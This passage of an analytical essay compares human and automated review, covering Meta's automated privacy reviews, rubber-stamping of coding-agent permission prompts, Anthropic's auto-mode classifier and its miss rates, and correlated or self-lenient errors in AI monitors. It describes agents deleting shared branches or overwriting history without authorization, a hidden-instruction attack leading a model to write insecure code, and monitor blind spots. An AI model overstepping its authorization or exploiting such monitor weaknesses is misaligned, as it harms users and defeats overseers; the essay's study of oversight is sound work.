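| Cost in a bad year | About $22,000 | $200,000 |

The average is the same, but with a shared fault a company could see no mistakes for years, conclude the reviewer was excellent, and then lose ten times the expected amount. Even $200,000 may be too low, because that estimate treats 10,000 leaks as 10,000 times as bad as one, and together they might expose the company's whole customer database.

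Shared faults, however, are easier to find and fix than independent errors. If a person carefully rechecks 1,000 randomly chosen commands and the errors are independent, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains none. If there is a shared fault, the sample will contain about ten bad commands, and almost certainly at least one. A single repair then prevents all the later mistakes. A company that rechecked its commands and made the repair after a week would have approved about 190 harmful commands, at a cost of less than $4,000. The check works only if the second reviewer does not have the same blind spot.

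Meta, for example, used an AI support chatbot to help people who were locked out of their Instagram accounts. The Decoder reports that a fault in the recovery tool let hackers send password reset links to unverified email addresses, and that they compromised at least 20,225 accounts in nearly seven weeks. A human support worker might also approve a fraudulent request, but as Android Authority points out, an automated system can repeat the mistake around the clock for anyone who discovers how to trigger it. Attackers look for such faults and send more bad requests once they find one, so the base rate of bad requests rises among the kinds the reviewer is worst at catching.

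### Deciding what counts as routine

Before a pipeline can give some items a quick check and others a careful one, somebody has to sort them. This sorting is a high-stakes decision, even though it looks administrative. A sorting rule applies to every later item that fits it, so an error in the rule affects all of them. The error is also hard to notice, because items wrongly labeled routine get the check least likely to reveal it.

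Suppose that 20 of 1,000 items are dangerous, and that a careful review catches 90% of dangerous items while a quick one catches 40%. If the sorting sends all 20 to careful review, about two get through. If it sends five of them to quick review instead, the expected number rises to 4.5. Misses more than double, even though neither kind of review has become less accurate.

Meta's product reviews are an example of such sorting. The company checks new features for risks such as privacy violations and harm to minors. A 2020 order by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, requires Meta to conduct a privacy review of every new or modified product before launch, according to the FTC's *Commission Order to Show Cause*.

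*Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) describes internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk reviews, almost all of which people had previously carried out. Under the old process, a feature could not go out to billions of users until risk assessors had approved it. Under the new one, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system that identifies risks and lists requirements. The team then confirms that it has met those requirements.

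Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that people would still handle "novel and complex issues". But the documents showed it was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. These areas hardly seem low-risk as a whole, though many individual changes within them may be trivial.

According to the documents, human review would also no longer be the default, and product teams would decide when to request it. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritize privacy. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger thought automation could improve the reviews up to a point, but warned that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss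 significant risks".

Meta has reasonable arguments for its approach. It reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, according to its *Privacy progress update*, and many of these must raise the same questions. Protti (2026), the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that experts often spent hours gathering information and filling in standard forms before a review could start. He says AI now applies standards more consistently and finds problems while engineers are still writing the code, which leaves experts more time for new and difficult cases.

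When Meta's existing requirements don't cover a product, senior experts make the important decisions, and the company turns those decisions into requirements for later products. This uses scarce expertise sensibly, as long as someone recognizes when a product is new in a way that matters. But one expert's mistake can spread to every later product that falls under the same requirement.

In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, doubt that the system can recognize new risks, arguing that AI can only replicate patterns from its training. This is too strong, because a capable model can suggest ways to misuse a product that no earlier review considered. Their better argument is that if a system learns from Meta's past approvals, it will inherit the company's past tolerance for risk. One of their main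 examples is an internal policy that allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. But Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved that policy, so the example is also evidence that human review at Meta could fail badly.

In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk organization, according to The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025), which relays a *New York Times* report. Insiders said most of these employees had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. AI would review "low-risk" updates and people would audit them afterward, and people would continue to review "high or novel risk" products. By March 2026, Protti was describing a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback — not the default". He wrote that in most cases AI does a first pass and experts double-check it for accuracy.

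If 90% of the reviews are now automated, about 1,620 a month are handled that way. If the system wrongly labeled even 1% of those as low-risk, about 16 risky changes a month would launch without a full human review. The later audits are supposed to catch such errors, so their results matter more than how many reviews Meta has automated. Protti says the program delivers "dramatically better outcomes", but his article doesn't include a miss rate or how often auditors disagree with the AI.

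In July 2026 Meta withdrew a feature that generated images from public Instagram accounts, days after launching it, as Bueno Rebolledo and Dey report in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*. The new reviews could have failed, or the company may have known about the risk and accepted it. The quick withdrawal shows that public criticism can provide an error signal, at least when users can see the mistake.

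A month later, Meta settled claims about teenagers' online safety with 51 states and territories for up to $17.1 billion. Protiviti's *Beyond Meta* (2026), a consulting firm's analysis, says the settlement includes a decade of commitments about Facebook and Instagram, with independent audits and public reports of the findings. The claims were not about automated review, so the settlement is not evidence that the automation failed. But the audits may show whether changes that Meta treated as low-risk broke the commitments, since Meta's own account of its reviews does not.

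## Rubber-stamping by human reviewers

Anthropic justifies auto mode largely by arguing that people were barely reviewing the commands that software now checks. A high approval rate seems to support this, but it can have other explanations.

### A test for rubber-stamping

A reviewer is rubber-stamping if they would approve bad items almost as often as good ones. Testing for this requires measuring both approval rates for the same reviewer. If the rates are nearly equal, an approval is almost no evidence that the item is good, however long the reviewer spent on it.

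The overall approval rate can't show whether reviewers are rubber-stamping. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate in Claude Code as a sign that many users click through by reflex, although it grants that most of the commands are probably safe. But suppose that 1% of 10,000 commands are bad. A reviewer who catches every bad command and wrongly stops 2% of the good ones would approve about 97% overall, and so would one who reads nothing and rejects 3% at random.

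| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad commands stopped (of 100) | 100 | 3 |
| Good commands stopped (of 9,900) | 198 | 297 |
| Share of all commands approved | 97% | 97% |

The careful reviewer and the random one have the same approval rate, even though the first is nearly ideal and the second is useless. Mecklenburg's prosecutors decline very few arrests, which could likewise reflect good police work or no screening at all.

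The test concerns the decision, not the reviewer's state of mind, and people can fail it for several reasons. One is automation bias, in which people trust a machine's output too much and, in the standard definition, use it "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing". Another is fatigue. A tired reviewer may not trust the machine at all and just want the prompts to stop. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Repeated approval may therefore be a poor sign of growing trust.

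Even an alert and skeptical reviewer can't judge a request from a prompt that leaves out what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". It looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. The prompt looks the same whether or not that code is harmless, so the reviewer can't tell without opening the script. The paper examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and links 31 of them to uninformative prompts and 80 to users who had let the agent act without asking.

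These causes need different remedies. A warning about the machine's error rate might reduce automation bias, but it won't help a tired reviewer, and rest won't help a reviewer who can't see what a script does.

### One dangerous command each

In August 2026, Anthropic published the most direct test of permission prompts so far. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with its classifier's on the same commands.

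| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers therefore caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. We can't tell whether the testers were rubber-stamping without also knowing how often they rejected harmless commands, which Anthropic doesn't report. If they did so about as often as ordinary users reject prompts, they approved roughly 97% of harmless commands and 86% of dangerous ones, so their approval was only weak evidence that a command was harmless.

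The testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. On the same assumption about harmless commands, they were by then approving 97% of those and 95% of dangerous ones, which amounts to rubber-stamping. The classifier's results did not change with session length. Some of the testers' decline may come from differences between people, because those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

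The study has other limits. Anthropic sells Claude Code and had commercial reasons to want this result, since it also reports that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted a database. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful, but probably not enough to make up for having nothing to lose.

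Each tester also saw only one planted command. This is enough to estimate the average catch rate, but not to tell whether everyone catches about one dangerous command in seven or one person in seven catches nearly all of them. In the second case, a company could greatly improve its oversight by finding the careful people and assigning the reviews to them.

None of these limits seems likely to reverse the result. Developers who were four times as careful with their own projects would still stop only about 54% of the dangerous commands. Real use also provides some evidence: among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, less than half the rate under manual approval. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users choose their own mode, and those who choose auto mode may work on different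 tasks.

Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval before it starts work. Users often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes, and plans may need correcting more often than commands do. Still, the gap suggests that developers will use their judgment when the question is about what they want, comes up rarely, and is in language they can follow.

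### Why attention fades

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in visual search, where people look for an object that is usually absent. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed the object 7% of the time when it appeared in half of the images and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1% of them, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards, and describes it as stubborn.

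For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service. They spread these over nine months so that only about 1% of all the cases showed cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single sitting, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed.

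The comparison is imperfect because one set of readings took place in a clinic and the other in a laboratory. But radiologists presumably have more reason to be careful with what they believe are real patients, which would shift the result in the opposite direction. The false alarm rate was also lower in the clinic (20% compared with 27%), although that difference could be due to chance.

This pattern of more misses and fewer false alarms suggests that people want more evidence before raising an alarm when bad items are rare. Signal detection theory, the usual mathematical model of such decisions, distinguishes between how well a person can tell good items from bad ones and the threshold of evidence at which they call an item bad. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies have consistently found that rarity mainly moves the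 threshold.

Some of this shift is rational. A reviewer who wants to minimize the total cost of errors should stop an item when

L > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M)

Here L is how many times more likely the evidence is if the item is bad than if it is good, p is the base rate of bad items, F is the harm from a false alarm and M is the harm from a miss. If the two errors are equally harmful, L must be above 1 to justify stopping an item when half of the items are bad, and above 99 when 1% are. But if a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold at a 1% base rate falls to about 0.1, so the reviewer should stop anything that doesn't look clearly harmless. The rarity of bad items is therefore a good reason to wave through commands that could at worst waste a few minutes, but not commands that could delete a live database.

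Feedback may make the shift worse. Caruso and colleagues describe a study of road hazards in which people became more reluctant to report rare hazards only when the researchers told them after each decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms there was nothing to find. Developers get similar feedback at permission prompts, because nearly every command they approve runs without visible harm.

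Lapses of attention matter too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people searched online for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and in 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, the experimenters asked whether the person had just been thinking about the task or about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect, which surprised the researchers. Mind wandering fits the decline in Anthropic's long sessions better than a change of threshold does, because the testers could learn that dangerous commands were rare only by sitting through harmless ones, which also bores people.

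Speed is another part of the problem. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people often respond too quickly when targets are rare, and that they catch many of these mistakes if they can correct their last answer. A short delay before an approved command runs might therefore help. But in experiments that Wolfe's group ran the same year, neither forcing people to slow down nor having two people search together helped. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one of the group's seven changes that worked was mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which is similar to planting test cases. This change also caused more false alarms.

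How often people miss a target depends on how rare that kind of target is, as well as how rare targets are overall. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A developer might similarly recognize a familiar command for deleting files but miss an unusual way of leaking a password.

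Rarity alone can't explain why Anthropic's testers missed so many dangerous commands, though. They caught 13.6% of them, while the radiologists still caught 70% of rare cancers in their daily work, even though cancers on a mammogram are often ambiguous and the commands were supposed to be clearly dangerous. The most likely reason is that a screening radiologist's job is to find cancer, whereas the testers' job was to write code and the prompts interrupted that work.

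### When people do check

Other recent experiments gave people more reason to examine an AI system's work, and they did better, but they still missed a lot.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which violated a requirement but passed the automatic tests. In one case, the code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%.

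Few of the participants who missed a defect were approving blindly. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond running the required tests, though in 23 of those it was only a generic step, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those they looked at it and didn't see the problem. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases with a rating, so reviewers' stated confidence is a poor guide to whether they are catching errors.

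The participants improved after the researchers showed them how their earlier solutions had done, fixing 28% of the silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second. A visible failure may also have made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the decline as suggestive.

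Medicine offers a clearer case of automation bias. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told them the system was 96% accurate, but its accuracy fell from 90% in the first block of ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, and finally zero. In the last block, the sound and its picture didn't match.

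The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Afterward, only six of them said without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and only 37.5% said they had noticed changes when asked directly. Half of the physicians had to record their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice, which researchers recommend for keeping people engaged, but this did not help. In the last block, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Their first judgments had not become less accurate over the session, so the advice was leading them to abandon correct answers.

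But the physicians were not rubber-stamping, because they overruled the AI more than half the time in the last block. The AI was wrong about every recording there, so always agreeing with it would have scored zero, and the physicians scored 58%. Someone can trust a machine too much and still provide a useful check on it. The first block shows the opposite problem. The physicians scored 81% and the AI 90%, so overruling a good system can make the result worse.

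Reviewers in other studies also accepted many AI errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, so their decisions did depend on whether the rating was wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered questions on which an AI model had low confidence, where human judgment should be most valuable. When they saw the model's wrong answers, they adopted them more than half the time.

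Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other respondents was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. The actions included running destructive commands and reading files that contain secrets, which may leave no trace in the code these developers review.

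Developers who knew about the dangers were not more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven types of action. These habits are self-reported, and approving a harmless action without close review can be reasonable. Still, the survey gives little reason to expect general awareness of risk to fix the problem. A specific warning may do better. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found in experiments that such a warning made people less likely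 to take on an AI system's bias, although the participants were not experts.

### What automation replaces

For permission prompts, the best available evidence suggests that streamlining raises the catch rate, contrary to what the argument from the misdemeanor courts assumes. Replacing the testers with the classifier would have let through the 6 dangerous commands that only the testers stopped, but blocked the 800 that only the classifier stopped. The classifier has its own weaknesses, but automating human review loses very little scrutiny where that review is already nominal.

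Nominal review can also do harm by making a system look safer than it is. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person formally supervises an AI system but has no practical capacity to judge it independently. A company that counts each click on "approve" as a safeguard may decide that it doesn't need another one. The paper recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority to disagree. *Beyond Automation* explains that the European Union's AI Act requires more than a reviewer's presence, because people must be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively and stay alert to automation bias.

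This defense of automation applies only where human review is a formality. The physicians and the *EduPanel* experts missed many errors, but they caught far more than Anthropic's testers did. A company that replaced them with software would need to show that the software did better on the same cases.

Defenders of human review can also reply that Anthropic compared its classifier with a bad form of human review. The company says that developers face prompts for dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in use show a raw command on a single line, which gives the reviewer very little information. Summaries of planned work and displays of the exact lines an agent would change are much more informative, but they are mostly used only for approving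 plans and file edits. The experiment therefore shows that the classifier does better than people answering the usual prompt, but not that it does better than people who review a few important actions with the relevant facts in front of them.

Some evidence suggests that better design would help. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the changed lines of code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review, perhaps because they are careful people or because the changes gave them something concrete to check. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action. Fewer prompts would also help, as would filtering out most of the harmless ones, because bad items would then be more common among the rest.

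People may also review better if they don't have to look at everything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers. Many of them tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the system was likely to make, or to concentrate on borderline grades.

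But even well-designed safeguards can fail. Making physicians judge first had a clear rationale, but it failed, as did most of the changes that Wolfe's group tried. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), a review of the research, describes the results as mixed and notes cases in which human operators caught a machine's errors.

A better form of human review would be worth having if it caught a good share of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, even if it did not match the classifier's 89% overall. The testers caught 6 of those 116, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that the classifier stopped, so the commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people as well. Keeping the ordinary prompt behind the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, and developers would still have had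 to answer every prompt.

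## When another AI model does the checking

The classifier that did much better than Anthropic's testers is an AI model made by the same company as the agent it checks. How much scrutiny it adds depends on what information it gets, how often it is wrong, and whether it makes the same mistakes as the agent or other reviewers.

### How auto mode reaches a decision

In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. Because the command affects a shared server, it goes to the classifier, which is supposed to block it.

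Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions. It removes everything the agent wrote to explain itself, so the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision by claiming, for example, that the user had implicitly agreed. It also removes the results of earlier actions, such as the contents of files and web pages. This protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads.

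The company tested other arrangements. When the classifier's input included the agent's messages and the results, it did worse on cases of overstepping. When the input included only the agent's actions, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things users had plainly asked for. The arrangement the company chose also has a drawback. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

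The classifier first works out what a command would do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents. It then compares the action with more than twenty default block rules. These cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security (by switching off logs, for instance), running code from untrusted sources, and skipping review or interfering with other people's work. A few exceptions allow harmless actions that match a rule, such as installing software the project already lists.

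In the last step, the classifier decides whether the user authorized the action. The standard is strict. A request to clean up branches does not authorize a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. There are some actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants one of those has to run the command personally or leave auto mode.

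A false alarm typically leads to only one retry, because the agent usually finds another way. Control returns to a person only after repeated blocks. A separate filter scans what the agent reads and attaches a warning to anything that looks like a prompt injection. When one agent delegates work to another, the classifier checks the assignment first, because the second agent's session would otherwise treat it as an instruction from the user.

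### The published error rates

Anthropic published one set of error rates in March 2026, when the classifier ran on its Claude Sonnet 4.6 model, and another in August, after several changes.

| Published | Measured on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March | 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic employees | 0.4% false alarms |
| March | 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped | 17% missed |
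| March | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% missed |
| August | 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11% missed |
| August | Artificial attacks from adversarial testing | 7% missed, down from 12% |

The August figures are the current ones, but the 17% remains the only miss rate measured on actions agents took in real work. It comes from about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. These came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test excluded overstepping that nobody noticed. The classifier may be worse at catching such cases.

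The drop from 17% to 11% also doesn't show that the classifier improved. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, but whether the real actions were dangerous often depended on what the user had agreed to. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. One user had asked an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), which doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

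Anthropic has not published a newer false alarm rate. It reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto since mid-May included a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is working. But if every action had an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, about 10% of 26-action sessions would include a block even if the agent never did anything wrong. We can't tell much from the number of blocks unless someone checks how many were justified.

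### The case for machine review

An automated reviewer does not get tired in long sessions the way Anthropic's testers apparently did. It also has no project to finish, unlike an engineer at a permission prompt.

Software can also check far more than people can. Researchers at Anthropic read about 50 transcripts a week, but the classifier checks every command that reaches it, before the command runs. It applies the same rules regardless of the hour or the seniority of the employee using the agent. A company can also withhold the agent's persuasive explanations from the classifier, which would be hard to do with a colleague who wants to know what is going on.

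The best argument for an automated reviewer may be that a company can retest it after every change. Anthropic had to hire 1,053 people, each shown one planted command, to learn how often people catch them, and testing a better prompt would mean hiring more. Anthropic can run a new version of the classifier on the same commands in an afternoon, so developers can find out before release if it misses something the old one caught. Any fix then applies to every user, whereas training one careless human reviewer doesn't improve the others.

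Retesting has limits. If developers tune a classifier against the same cases for long enough, it will score well on those cases whether or not it has improved elsewhere. The test also has to resemble real use, and some tests that look realistic don't. Still, for a high volume of similar commands with recognizable dangers, the reasons to prefer software are strong, and the available figures support them.

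### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

Adding a second automated reviewer helps only if it catches bad items that the first one misses. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of bad items. Together they miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they fail on exactly the same items.

Most real cases fall somewhere in between. For two reviewers with the same miss rate m, the share of bad items that both miss is

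m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Here r is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they always coincide.

| Correlation between misses | Bad items that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Even a fairly low correlation of 0.25 more than triples the number of bad items that get past both reviewers. Some correlation is unavoidable because some items are hard for everyone. For example, the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. But language models also learn from much of the same text and are trained in similar ways, so they may share mistakes that a person would not make.

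*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of whether models make the same mistakes, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On a second set, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

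These percentages can't be used directly in the formula, because they measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer once both have failed. For a pipeline that only approves or blocks, the relevant figure is how often both fail on the same item. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. It compares the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If two reviewers' misses were as strongly correlated as those forecast errors, reviewers who each missed 10% would both miss the same 8% or so. A bad forecast is different from a missed command, however, and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

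Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the majority often outvoted the models that were right.

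That last figure is more encouraging for safety review than for a legal exam. Someone taking an exam doesn't know which of the 15 models to believe, but a developer can block a command if any one of them objects. This would catch many more bad commands than a majority vote, but it would also raise more false alarms. If 15 reviewers each wrongly stopped 0.4% of harmless commands, and did so independently, together they would stop almost 6%.

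A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues shows how often language models can reject the same applicants. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were probably a poor fit, so agreement about them isn't always an error. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects can't count on the other 19 firms to judge the application independently.

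*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. This reduces the benefit of adding a second reviewer, but it doesn't mean that better models make oversight worse. Two reviewers that each miss 2% of problems will jointly miss at most 2%, even if they miss the same problems. That is better than two reviewers that each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.25 between their misses.

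### Models that judge their own work

A model that checks its own output, or a closely related model's, may grade too leniently as well as miss errors it would make itself. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It overrated models from its own company by an especially large amount. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* likewise finds that AI judges favor models similar to themselves.

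Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, isolated a different kind of leniency. The ten models they tested tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared earlier in the conversation as something the model itself had done than when it appeared in a fresh conversation as material from the user.

In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when the leak was its own previous action. Reversals in the other direction were a fifth to a tenth as common. In one coding experiment, the researchers hid instructions in a project's files that led the model to write insecure code. The model was five times as likely to approve the resulting change when it reviewed the change as its own work.

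The bias also makes it harder to tell good work from bad. When GPT-5 rated its own code in a fresh conversation, a working solution had a 99% chance of scoring higher than a broken one. When it wrote and rated the code in a single response, the chance fell to 89%, mainly because it rated the broken solutions higher. Giving models more room to reason did not consistently help. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, so the bias seems to come from the layout of the conversation.

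This suggests that an easy remedy is to have a separate model session do the review. Auto mode already does this and also removes the agent's own explanations, so it should avoid the worst of the problem. An agent that checks its own work before reporting to the user lacks that protection.

The study also shows how retesting a monitor can mislead developers. The bias was strongest when models judged actions they had just generated, and weak or absent when the researchers inserted examples written by someone else. Developers often test monitors on a fixed set of such examples. A monitor could therefore score well on every retest and still be too lenient when it reviews its own actions.

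### Two tests of machine judgment

Blocking a dangerous command usually means recognizing a known kind of danger. Other reviews require weighing evidence, and there the results are less reassuring.

Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, tested AI on work very similar to that of the misdemeanor courts. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo, a ChatGPT model, write memos on whether to prosecute, based on 20 real police reports about shoplifting and drug offenses. Each memo came with a score, and a score above the midpoint favored filing charges. The researchers varied the suspect's name and race, wrote prompts for both prosecutors and defense lawyers, and made a second version of every report with a legal flaw. With repeated runs, they collected more than 144,000 responses.

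The memos leaned toward prosecution. Average scores were above the midpoint for nearly every version, including those written for the defense, and fell below it only when the case had a severe flaw. The suspect's race made no significant difference. With a detailed defense prompt, a minor flaw lowered the score by about 4 points out of 100, a moderate flaw by 6 and a severe one by 35. One memo noted that the substance had not tested positive for cocaine but still predicted that the prosecution would probably go ahead. Another ignored the statement in the police report that the suspects had paid for the items.

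The evidence of bias is weaker than the number of memos suggests. Pulvino and colleagues designed the defense prompts to find out what a defense lawyer should expect the prosecutor to do. Many prosecutors charge nearly everyone the police arrest, so predicting prosecution may be accurate. By the researchers' own definition, minor flaws should not change a decision much. The small effect of moderate flaws is more worrying because such flaws could create reasonable doubt, but only 4 of the 20 reports had one. GPT-3.5-Turbo is also very old, and the researchers did not give the same reports to human prosecutors.

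In the memos, longer prompts made the model more likely to mention a legal problem but often barely changed the score, and this pattern may still apply to newer models. Anthropic's classifier made a similar mistake when it recognized a dangerous action and then approved it. A written explanation that mentions the right concern is therefore poor evidence that the concern affected the decision.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a harder kind of judgment with much newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was confident that one proposal was clearly better, and the models had to pick that proposal.

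The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would get 50%, and the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with them 77% of the time. Nearly all the other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Those two were among the best models on general tests of agents, so skill at those tasks doesn't guarantee good judgment of research proposals.

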